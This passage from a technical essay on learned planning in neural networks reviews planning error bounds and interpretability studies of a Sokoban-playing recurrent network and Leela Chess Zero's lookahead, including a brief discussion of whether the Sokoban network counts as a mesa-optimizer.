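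Grimm and colleagues tested the idea with models too small to represent everything. In several simple tasks, including moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible. The advantage was especially large for the smallest models. A rough model can therefore be useful well before it is an accurate simulator, which counts against premise 2. But the researchers supplied the value functions and planning procedure, so the model did not have to develop alongside them.

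Their paper interprets MuZero, a game-playing program that runs a tree search on a learned model, as an application of the same principle. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the program's model generalizes poorly to policies it has not seen, which limits how much further planning can improve play. MuZero gets around this partly because a learned policy steers the search toward actions for which the model is more accurate. The model, the evaluator and the policy are separate components in the code, but they are fitted to one another, and a new goal could make the model useless.

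### Trading depth for a better evaluator

A planner with separate parts doesn't need perfect ones. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, analyse an agent that uses a learned world model to look H steps ahead, adds up the rewards along the way and applies a learned evaluator to the last state. They prove that its return falls short of the best possible by at most

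2/(1 − γ^H) × [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v ],

where

C = ε_m R_max Σ tγ^t + γ^H H ε_m V_max,

and the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1. The terms are:

- ε_v, the evaluator's largest error for any state;
- ε_m, the world model's largest error, measured as the share of probability it puts on the wrong next states;
- ε_p, how far the plan the agent finds falls short of the best plan under its own model and evaluator;
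- R_max and V_max, the largest possible reward for one step and the largest value the evaluator can give.

The factor γ^H makes the evaluator matter less as the agent looks further ahead. The term C covers the world model's errors, which accumulate with each predicted step.

In a corridor task where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and nothing else is rewarded, R_max and V_max can both be 1. Let γ be 0.9, ε_v be 0.04 and ε_m be 0.001, and suppose that the agent always finds the best plan. For H = 5, γ^H is about 0.590 and the sum is about 7.33, so C is 0.0073 + 0.0030 = 0.0103. The evaluator adds 0.590 × 0.04 = 0.0236. Multiplying the total, 0.0339, by 2/(1 − 0.590) gives a bound of about 0.166.

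| Depth H | Evaluator's share | World model's share | Bound | Bound with ε_v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.018 | 0.738 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.166 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.084 | 0.126 | 0.094 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.133 |

Going from depth 1 to depth 5 cuts the evaluator's share by a factor of about six. An evaluator with errors one sixth as large would give the same reduction at depth 1. Greater depth can therefore substitute for a better evaluator, and vice versa, within limits set by the world model. The bound is lowest at depth 11 with the poorer evaluator and at depth 5 with the better one.

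This trade-off depends on the rewards. If the agent could earn 1 at every step, V_max would be 10, and the world model's share would be 0.18 at every depth. Deeper lookahead would then always lower the bound. However, a separate analysis by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, finds that an agent that estimates its model from data can get a better policy by planning with a shorter horizon than the true one. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that see only part of their situation. Deeper planning may therefore not help until the world model improves.

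Sikchi and colleagues also tested lookahead on simulated robots. In one set of experiments, they trained evaluators on fixed datasets with two existing methods, then added lookahead when the robots ran. The evaluators were already useful without lookahead, and adding it raised average performance by about 16% with one method and 29% with the other.

### Why a bound on error is not a path for training

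The bound applies to a system that already looks H steps ahead, evaluates the end states and searches for the best plan. It limits how much performance the system can lose by doing these jobs imperfectly. This is good evidence that partly accurate components can be worth having, but it doesn't explain how the first crude versions arise.

Reducing the upper bound on the loss also does not necessarily reduce the loss itself. An evaluator that overrates every state by the same large amount has a large ε_v, but it makes the same choices as a perfect evaluator if every plan has the same length. In the corridor with the hard threshold, raising k from 0.02 to 0.08 brings the activations closer to the correct values for γ = 0.9 and reduces the largest error from 0.88 to 0.82, but the agent behaves the same way, so its loss doesn't change.

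Bounds of this kind can also be very loose. Lobel and Parr examine the standard bound on how far a faulty world model can distort the value of a policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a model that misplaces 10% of the probability at each step, this bound allows an error of 990, although no value can exceed 100. The bound is so loose because it lets the misplaced probability add up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr's corrected bound is about 91, and they prove that no smaller bound holds in every case. The term C in Sikchi and colleagues' theorem adds up model errors in the same way as the standard bound.

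Finally, the sizes of the errors depend on training. Sikchi and colleagues let the lookahead planner collect the data, while the evaluator learned from a simpler policy that did not look ahead. The planner and the policy came to choose different actions, so the evaluator had to evaluate actions that its training data covered badly. On a simulated walking task, the combination learned poorly until the researchers forced the planner to stay close to the simpler policy. The theorem still held, but it treats ε_v as a fixed number, and adding lookahead had changed how the evaluator learned.

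## A Sokoban network whose planning has been taken apart

The corridor agent's designer supplied its map, goal detector and step rule. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned comparable components from the game's rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues found a learned counterpart of the corridor's k in this network, and researchers have traced the network's plans from the first marks beside a box to the move it makes.

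### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban is played on a walled grid. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. A good first move may depend on what has to happen dozens of moves later.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network's design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and trained it on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 playing area. The network earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.01 points per step in the original study and 0.1 in the later work by Taufeeque's group.

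The network has three recurrent layers, whose memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. Each of these numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a channel, so the network has 96 channels. The layers update their channels by convolution, using small sets of shared weights called kernels. One update passes detailed information only to neighbouring squares, but a shortcut also spreads a rough summary of each channel across the whole board. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, making nine updates in sequence, and keeps its memory for the next move. A final block of ordinary layers uses the memory to compute a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

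The network had no built-in search routine or rules of the game, and it was not trained to predict the next board, so researchers call it model-free. Training used the usual reinforcement-learning rule, with the network's own estimate of reward as the expected result. Training also adjusted that estimate towards the rewards that followed.

After a billion steps of play, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and a value iteration network, which has a built-in planning procedure, solved 56%. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, and one test was whether extra time helped the network. They made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level so the network could update its memory without acting. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

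The network also learned to take extra steps that give it time to plan. In some levels the player walks back to the same square without touching a box, although every step lowers the score. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports 13,702 such cycles. Most began in the first five steps of a level, and making the player stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early cycles. The accuracy of the network's internal plan also rose about 60% more per step during cycles than at comparable moments outside them.

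### Reading and rewriting the plan

The network could play better with more time for reasons other than planning, so researchers looked for the plan itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own network of the same design. They used probes to read two facts about each square: the direction in which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either value can also be "never". Each probe used only the activations at that square.

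The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes for the player's move a given number of steps ahead did much worse, and only modestly better than probes on the raw board. So the network appears to store its plan as a map of directions on the board rather than a list of moves.

To test whether the network uses this map, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player can take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which a box can take a short or a long route to its target. Without intervention, the network chooses the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the appropriate arrow to the activations at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by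 the long route.

| Layer | Probe score, boxes | Probe score, player | Box took the long route | Player took the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 56% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 73% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 81% | 99% |

The probe scores account for both missed and false arrows, and a perfect score is 1. Probes on the raw board scored about 0.25 for boxes and 0.23 for the player. Steering along random directions of similar size succeeded in 4% to 32% of box levels and about 30% of player levels. Probes read box routes most accurately at the second layer, but steering changed those routes most effectively at the third.

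Another set of levels shows how far ahead the network plans. The player starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so would block a corridor with another box and target at the far end. To solve at least half the levels, the network needed no extra time when the corridor had length 2, but three steps of standing still when it had length 14. During those steps, the plan grew backwards from the far end, and once it reached the entrance, the arrow for the push that would block the corridor changed.

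### How a route takes shape

Probes show what the plan contains but not how the network builds it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels and the kernels that connect them. They found that 59 channels, which they call path channels, hold routes: 20 for boxes, 10 for the player, and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

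Each box channel represents one direction of movement. High activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. A route that goes down twice and then right twice appears as two active squares in a "box down" channel and two in a "box right" channel.

A route begins when kernels that take the board as input activate a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading up to each target. Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, then lengthen these fragments. A forward kernel copies activation to the next square in the channel's direction, and a backward kernel copies it to the square before. The fragments from the box and the target grow until they meet. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route can turn. Their weights are smaller than those of the forward and backward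 kernels, so a route usually turns only when it cannot continue straight.

On their own, these kernels would extend a route through walls and past targets. The network prevents this by adding negative values to the path channels at such squares. The negative values also let the network back out of dead ends, because the kernels copy negative activation too. The forward kernels can erase a fragment that grew backwards from a target, and the backward kernels can erase one that grew forwards from a box.

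On one 20×20 level, a route growing backwards from the target reached a fork. Going straight activated the "down" channel strongly, while turning activated the "right" channel only weakly, so the route continued straight. It then turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative activation from the second wall travelled back along the route and weakened the "down" channel at the fork. This allowed the "right" channel to become active, and the route grew along the other branch until it met the fragment coming from the box.

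At the fork, the options compete through a winner-takes-all mechanism. In the short-term channels, each direction suppresses the others at the same square, so a slight lead soon becomes a complete win. Separate channels store moves that are roughly 10 to 50 steps away, and these moves are not suppressed in this way. The network needs the separate channels when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other. Once the first box has passed, its move disappears from the short-term channels and the stored move for the second box replaces it.

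The last stage turns routes into an action. To push a box down, the player must stand above it, so one kernel copies the box's "down" route into a player channel, shifted up by one square. Four channels then pick out the next move at the player's position, and four more spread it over the whole board as input to the final block.

### Several roles in one kernel

The mechanism performs all three roles in planning, but its pieces do not match them one to one.

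| Piece | Predict | Evaluate | Select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting marks at boxes and targets | Where a first push leads | Squares that lead to a target score high | |
| Plan-extension kernels | Which square a box reaches next | Carry good and bad scores along the route | Favour straight routes over turns |
| Negative values at obstacles | The move is impossible | The route is bad | |
| Winner-takes-all kernels | | | Keep the strongest direction |
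| Next-move channels | | | Turn the route into an action |

A simplified example shows how one kernel can do several of these jobs. Suppose the last open square of a route has activation 0.6, the wall square beyond it has −0.8, and the kernel between them has a weight of 0.9. The kernel adds 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72 to the open square, which leaves −0.12, and the route loses its last square. If the square beyond were open and had an activation of +0.8, the same weight would add 0.72 and strengthen the route. The weight's position in the kernel encodes where a push takes the box. The weight also passes a score from one square to the next, and the size of the result helps determine which direction wins.

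The negative values are just as hard to assign to a single role. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned model of the game, because they rule out impossible moves, and also as part of something like a value function, because they mark a route as bad. The network avoids a move whether a box can't go there or isn't worth sending there, so it doesn't need to distinguish the two cases.

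### Ablation and steering

If the path channels hold the plan, deleting their memory should harm play more than deleting the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the board and the remaining channels. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%. The experiment distinguishes memory for plans from other memory, but it can't separate prediction from evaluation because both take place in the path channels.

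The researchers next edited channels to make the network choose a different move, testing this across 10,000 steps of play. Editing the board-wide next-move channels worked 99.7% of the time, editing box channels 86.3%, and editing player channels 53.2%. The rate for player channels is lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Edits using the 2024 study's probes had worked 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

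To test the account of backtracking, the researchers looked for moments when the activation of a planned square fell by more than half in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. They then made the negative value positive. This prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. A lower figure is expected in short-term channels, where negative values also come from the winner-takes-all competition and from heuristics against getting boxes stuck. On the 20×20 level, the same edit made the network draw its route through the wall.

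The original network solves the 20×20 level but fails on 30×30 and 40×40 versions, because activation fades as a route gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, the network solved the level at sizes up to 40×40. It also solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, whereas before it had failed from 16×16 upwards. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but in the detailed results a factor of 1.4 left the plan for a 40×40 level stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. If the same kernels both extend and erase routes, strengthening them could plausibly upset the balance between extending and erasing.

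### Why the network prefers short routes

The network loses points for every step, so it does better if it takes short routes, and it usually does. Taufeeque and colleagues found no penalty for longer routes in the path channels, although such a penalty would be a natural way to favor short ones. The corridor agent has one, because its activation shrinks with distance from the goal.

Short routes win because the network completes them first. Suppose a route grows by one square at each end per update. A 7-square route is then complete after four updates and a 13-square route after seven. The completed route gains strength, and the winner-takes-all mechanism suppresses the longer route before it can connect.

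If this explanation is right, a head start should make the network choose a longer route. The researchers built a level with routes of length 7 and 13, and started the network with both partly drawn, leaving two squares to fill on each. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activation and won. When they left three squares to fill on the longer route and two on the shorter, the shorter one won, and total length made no difference in either case.

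The network therefore does prefer short routes, but the path channels contain no number representing this preference that an experimenter could read or edit. The network's separate estimate of future reward must reflect the penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, route length affects the estimate without affecting the choice of route.

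### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and therefore that such agents exist, because it has an internal planning process and a learned value function. This value function differs from the training reward by leaving out the penalty for each step, a difference they consider harmless.

The 2019 definition requires both internal search and an explicitly represented objective. The group's two papers give conflicting evidence on search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that the network doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They could not find a value for each plan with a probe, and the benefit of extra time on a level was unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine there. The 2025 paper provides some of the missing evidence for search. Two complete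 routes for a box can be active at once, each with a strength, and removing the kernels through which they compete leaves both in place. This is a search among candidates, although the network compares them square by square as they grow and never scores a finished plan as a whole.

The objective is harder to find. The activations in the path channels are scores. The winner-takes-all mechanism acts on them, and editing them changes what the network does. If "explicitly represented" covers such scores, the network has an explicitly represented objective. But a score for a particular route is different from a standard for scoring routes. In Shannon's chess scheme, the standard is the function f, which a programmer can rewrite. In the Sokoban network, it is spread over the kernels that start routes at targets, the negative values at walls and the speed at which routes grow, and the part that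 favours short routes is not in the scores.

Some evidence suggests that the network has a stable goal of connecting boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues gave it levels with no player on the board, where no move could have any effect, and it still planned routes from boxes to targets, though in some cases the plan later vanished. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network planned another. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept the old route. This fits a process that looks for a workable connection better than one that compares the lengths of all available routes.

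None of these interventions replaces the goal. Moving the endpoints of a route, like moving the goal square in the corridor, doesn't change what makes a route good. To pass the earlier goal-replacement test, the network would have to be made to select for a different quality, for example routes with many turns. Until it passes that test, it is a mesa-optimizer only on the looser reading of the definition.

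### How planning arose during training

The irreducibility argument is about how planning develops, and this network is one of the few for which researchers have examined checkpoints. Bush and colleagues saved a copy every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes on each copy and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when it first stood still for five steps.

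The probe scores rose mostly near the start of training. At 50 million steps they were still somewhat below their final level, so the plan kept improving slowly after that. The benefit from extra time grew over the same period, and copies with more readable plans tended to benefit more. The network also learned early to improve its plan while standing still. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) likewise found that, in a network trained for 2 billion steps, most of the benefit from extra time developed within the first 70 million.

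One result looks more abrupt. In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues measured the connections among the short-term box channels with

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|),

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight between different directions. A winner-takes-all mechanism needs a positive self and a negative cross. The measure jumped from −1 to +1 at around 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, and the paper describes this as a rapid phase transition.

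The formula exaggerates the jump because it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the two weights have opposite signs, however small they are. The measure is 1 when self is 0.01 and cross is −0.01 (0.02/0.02), and also when self is 0.5 and cross is −0.2 (0.7/0.7). According to the same appendix, both averages were near zero for the first 10 million steps and kept growing in magnitude long after the jump, to about 0.5 and −0.2, so the weights seem to have strengthened gradually.

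The evidence therefore favours early and fairly gradual growth over a long plateau followed by sudden success. It doesn't settle whether each piece was useful before the others existed. The appendix on weights follows only the competition between directions, not the kernels that extend routes, and the checkpoint studies include no ablations of early copies. The probes predict the network's own future behaviour, so their scores could rise partly because that behaviour becomes more regular.

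Even so, the task often rewards partial planning. A box beside a target needs little more than the starting marks, a box three squares away needs a short extension, and each box earns a point even if the level remains unsolved. This resembles the staircase functions, in which each term makes the next one easier to learn. Consistent with this, Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of those levels than networks trained on more varied sets solved of theirs. They believe that a varied set works as a natural curriculum, with easy levels leading to harder ones.

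The reward estimate may also have helped. Information about which boxes can reach a target, and how far they have to go, helps predict how many points are still to come. Training corrects this estimate directly, and the estimate uses the same memory as the choice of move. Information about routes could therefore have lowered the loss before it improved any moves. Nobody has tested this, but it is the kind of separate reward that greatly shortened the plateau in the abc model.

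### Replaceable parts and the help from the grid

Part of the network is modular. Each direction has its own channels, and the memory for plans is largely separate from the rest. If an experimenter disables the winner-takes-all kernels between two directions, the network still constructs both routes but no longer selects one. Selection is therefore at least partly separable under intervention, which is one of the four senses given earlier.

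The final block, which reads out the action, can also be replaced. It holds about 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million weights and accepts only one size of board. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple readout of 135 weights, which matched the original's choice of move 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. With this readout and no retraining of the recurrent layers, the network solved only 64 of 484 levels larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, but this still shows that its planning doesn't depend on one particular readout.

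Prediction and evaluation are entangled. The same kernels determine where a box can go and how good it is to send it there, so changing a kernel changes both. The network therefore has no world model or evaluator that could exist without the other. A forward kernel that has learned to copy activation one square to the right already contributes a little to both prediction and evaluation.

The network's designers did not build in a planning algorithm, and Guez and colleagues describe the design's built-in assumptions as weak. But the grid-shaped memory gives the network a place to store something about each square, and convolution applies whatever the network learns about one square to all the others. A push works the same way everywhere in Sokoban, so one small kernel per direction can describe it. The repeated updates provide the loop that lengthens a route. When Guez and colleagues replaced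 the grid-shaped layers with flat ones, but kept the three layers and three passes, the success rate fell from 99% to 74%. The flat version also gained nothing from extra time in their tests.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks with this architecture from different random starts. They found path channels and plan-extension kernels in all four, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most. They reverse-engineered only this architecture, on this one game. Their account doesn't explain what makes the network switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by a single square sometimes changes which route wins.

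Repeated passes through the same layers may matter less than the grid. Bush and colleagues also studied a feedforward network with 24 convolutional blocks, each with its own weights. Probes read box routes more and more accurately up to about the tenth block, and the player's path up to about the sixteenth, as if each block extended the plan a little. Steering also changed the network's routes, especially at the first block. The forum author who doubted that training would repeat the same machinery in layer after layer had networks of this kind in mind. The evidence is preliminary, and in two of the four levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the network had no working plan by the tenth block. This network also had the grid, so each block could apply one learned rule to the whole board at once.

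## Look-ahead and learned preferences in a chess network

The Sokoban network's planned routes usually determine its moves. Lookahead has less influence on the moves chosen by the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This network uses information about moves several steps ahead, but sometimes the winning move appears in its middle layers and the network still plays a safer one.

### One body with two outputs

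Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million weights. It holds 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each layer has 24 attention heads that pass information between squares. Two small output blocks take the last layer's activations as input. The policy output gives each legal move a probability based on the activations at the move's starting and ending squares. The value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Both outputs share all 15 layers, which form the body of the network.

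In normal play, the engine runs a tree search around the network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule it follows. At each position in the tree, the search takes the move with the highest

Q + cP√T / (1 + N),

where P is the policy output's probability for the move, N is how often the search has already tried it, T is the number of tries for all moves there, Q is the average value found beyond the move, and c sets how much P counts. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A eight times and move B once. If A has P = 0.8 and Q = 0.1, it scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 3/9 ≈ 0.37. If B has P = 0.1 and Q = 0.5, it scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.65, so the search tries B next. Good results can thus outweigh a low initial probability.

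Training then adjusts the policy output to match the share of tries each move received, and the value output to predict the result of the game. *Chessformer* (2026) describes this as distilling a search-assisted version of a network back into the network. Most of the studies below use a version of Leela trained on searches guided by an earlier model.

By the standards of the irreducibility argument, this training gives the network a lot of help. Any shift in the policy output's probabilities towards the search's shares lowers the loss, even if the top move is still wrong, and evaluation is rewarded separately. A defender of the argument could add that programmers had already built a complete planner to produce the answers. But the network is trained only on the search's conclusions, not the steps that led to them, so it has to develop its own way of reaching them in a single pass.

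### Three tests for lookahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network with the search switched off. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a tiny network with 390,000 weights did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and a White rook gives mate on h4, the third move counting both sides. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

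Their first test was activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the solution no longer worked, then copied the activations of one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. They chose alterations that hardly affected the tiny network, because a shallow heuristic would probably miss them too. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

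The second test traced how information moves between squares. One attention head in layer 12 often links the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, although the network has about 1.5 million such links. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. Other heads link squares according to how a particular type of piece moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the third move's piece from carrying information out of that move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect.

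A probe that received the first move's target identified the third move's target with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

The patching and cutting tests show that the network uses the information, which the probe alone could not show. This is lookahead in the sense used here, with a depth of three single moves. The tests do not establish explicit search, because Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Their puzzles are also unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the rest.

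### Longer lines and competing moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy declined with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still higher than for a random network. The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth move. It seems to respond to a pattern of squares, such as a capture on the square just reached followed by a move elsewhere, whether the pattern begins at the first move or the third. The network can therefore use some of the same components to look different numbers of moves ahead.

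Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the first square of one line made the other line's first move more likely. Patching a square that mattered only for a line's third move often had the same effect. The later consequences of one option can thus affect the network's preference for another, which is closer to search than anything in the earlier study.

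A newer Leela network also appears to process candidate moves side by side. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's calculations into simpler features and traced which ones raised each move's probability. They describe the resulting pathways for different moves as highly parallel. However, neither study shows a procedure that generates new candidates and continues until it has compared them.

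These mechanisms also depend on the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned many patterns spanning several moves could also store the third move's square and use it to choose the first. Positions unlike those in training, or chess with slightly changed rules, would be a better test, since a general procedure should handle them more easily than stored patterns would.

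### Reading out a move at every layer

Sandmann and colleagues asked which move Leela would play if its computation stopped early. They used a version of the logit lens, a method that passes activations from a middle layer to the output block as if they came from the last layer. Each of Leela's layers has an attention step and then a feedforward step, which processes every square separately. The researchers ran the network normally up to a chosen layer, set the results of all later attention and feedforward steps to zero, and passed the resulting activations to the policy output. They kept the later layers' rescaling of activations because the policy output was trained on activations in that form.

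The policy output was never trained to read the middle layers, so its readouts from them could have been meaningless. To check, the researchers had the readouts play chess against one another. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Readout | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
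| Layer 14, the full network | 2268 |

The readouts play real but poor chess, and they improve most in the last two layers. The middle layers rank moves in an order almost unrelated to the final one. They spread probability across moves about as widely as the last layer does, so the network mostly reorders the moves instead of steadily concentrating probability on one it ranked highly early on.

### Puzzles the network solves and then loses

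Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if a middle layer ranks the right move first but the final output doesn't. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved, using selection rules close to those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to find the rest of the winning line once given the first move. The same forgetting occurs in Leela networks of other sizes.

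In one example, Black can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen with a capture on f1. The readout gives this capture 60% at layer 11, 88% at layer 12 and 31% at layer 13. The final output gives it 5.8% and ranks a queen retreat to c8 higher, at 37%.

A correct readout alone does not show that lookahead found the move. At layer 0 in this example, the capture already leads with 46%, but four queen captures together have 98%, so the early layers probably just favour captures. The researchers therefore repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, cutting the single link in layer 12 reduced the final probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

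By the researchers' measure, lookahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could use for patching, but how often it was needed is less certain. They tested this on the 2,068 puzzles in which lookahead was present and layer 13 still ranked the right move first. Cutting the link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Cutting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds on how often lookahead was needed, because information can also travel by other paths. Even so, heuristics alone may have been enough to put the right move first in many of the puzzles.

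### A preference for safe play

The solutions that get lost are mostly aggressive. Of the 8,648 puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety, so they measured what each layer favours using terms from an old handwritten Stockfish evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For a term c, a layer's preference is

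Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m. If a layer gives 80% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 20% to one that worsens it by 30, its preference for king safety is 8 − 6 = 2. Over 10,000 ordinary positions, the late layers increasingly favoured protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered the network against these preferences. Using ordinary positions, they calculated which direction in the activations would most increase the final preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction at layer 13. They chose the strength of this shift using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

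This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the steering does more than restore lost solutions. It raised the share of the 10,000 puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so a more aggressive network would do better on them even if nothing had been overridden. Two other results support the researchers' explanation. Steering in random directions helped much less. And when they steered as early as layer 2, about three quarters of the gain on recovered puzzles appeared only in the final layer, as if steering had mainly weakened the late change of move.

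Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network. White's queen could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. From their tracing, they attribute the mistake to too much weight on defence around White's g2 pawn.

### What the training search would have chosen

The preference for safety might reflect the network's training targets. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from the training procedure on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's tries went to the right move, and that move received the most tries in 99.4% of puzzles. So if these positions had occurred in training, the target would have been the solution. The researchers think the positions most likely never occurred in training, and that the network carried over a preference that works well in ordinary positions.

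The late layers are useful overall, since the last one alone adds about 600 rating points. Even on the forgotten puzzles, the engine can find the right first move by searching. With the normal network, it plays that move in 53.7% of the puzzles after examining 8 positions and in 97.8% after 800. If the search takes its initial move probabilities from layer 13 instead, the figure after 8 positions is 75.3%.

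Lookahead can also reduce the training loss without determining the move, which bears on premise 2. The policy output's loss depends on the probability of each move, not just on which move ranks first. If the training search put all its tries on the queen sacrifice, the loss would be −ln 0.058 ≈ 2.8 with the link in layer 12 intact, and −ln 0.010 ≈ 4.6 without it. The link would lower the loss even though the network plays the wrong move either way, so gradient descent could preserve it. A crude form of lookahead could be useful in this way alongside much stronger heuristics, long before it could determine the move. The finished network isn't enough to establish whether Leela's lookahead began like this, because that depends on what happened during training.

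### How far value and choice come apart

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives a higher chance of winning for the position after the right move than for the position after the network's own choice. The comparison uses two new inputs, each with a move already made, so the network does not have to do the first step of prediction. The result therefore does not show that the network evaluates the moves correctly in the original position and then fails to use that evaluation when choosing.

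At the puzzle position itself, the two outputs agree much better. There the value output gives an average chance of winning of only 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% after the right move. In the queen sacrifice, it goes from 1.4% to 99.8%. Sandmann and colleagues compared the first figure with a version of the Bellman equation that averages over the network's own moves instead of taking the best one:

V(s) = Σ π(m) V(position after m).

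The right side comes to 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of it comes from the correct move, which has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to a win about 76% of the time by the value output's estimate. The value of a position therefore reflects how likely the network is to play the winning move. Similarly, the predictions stored in the successor representation depend on the agent's habits.

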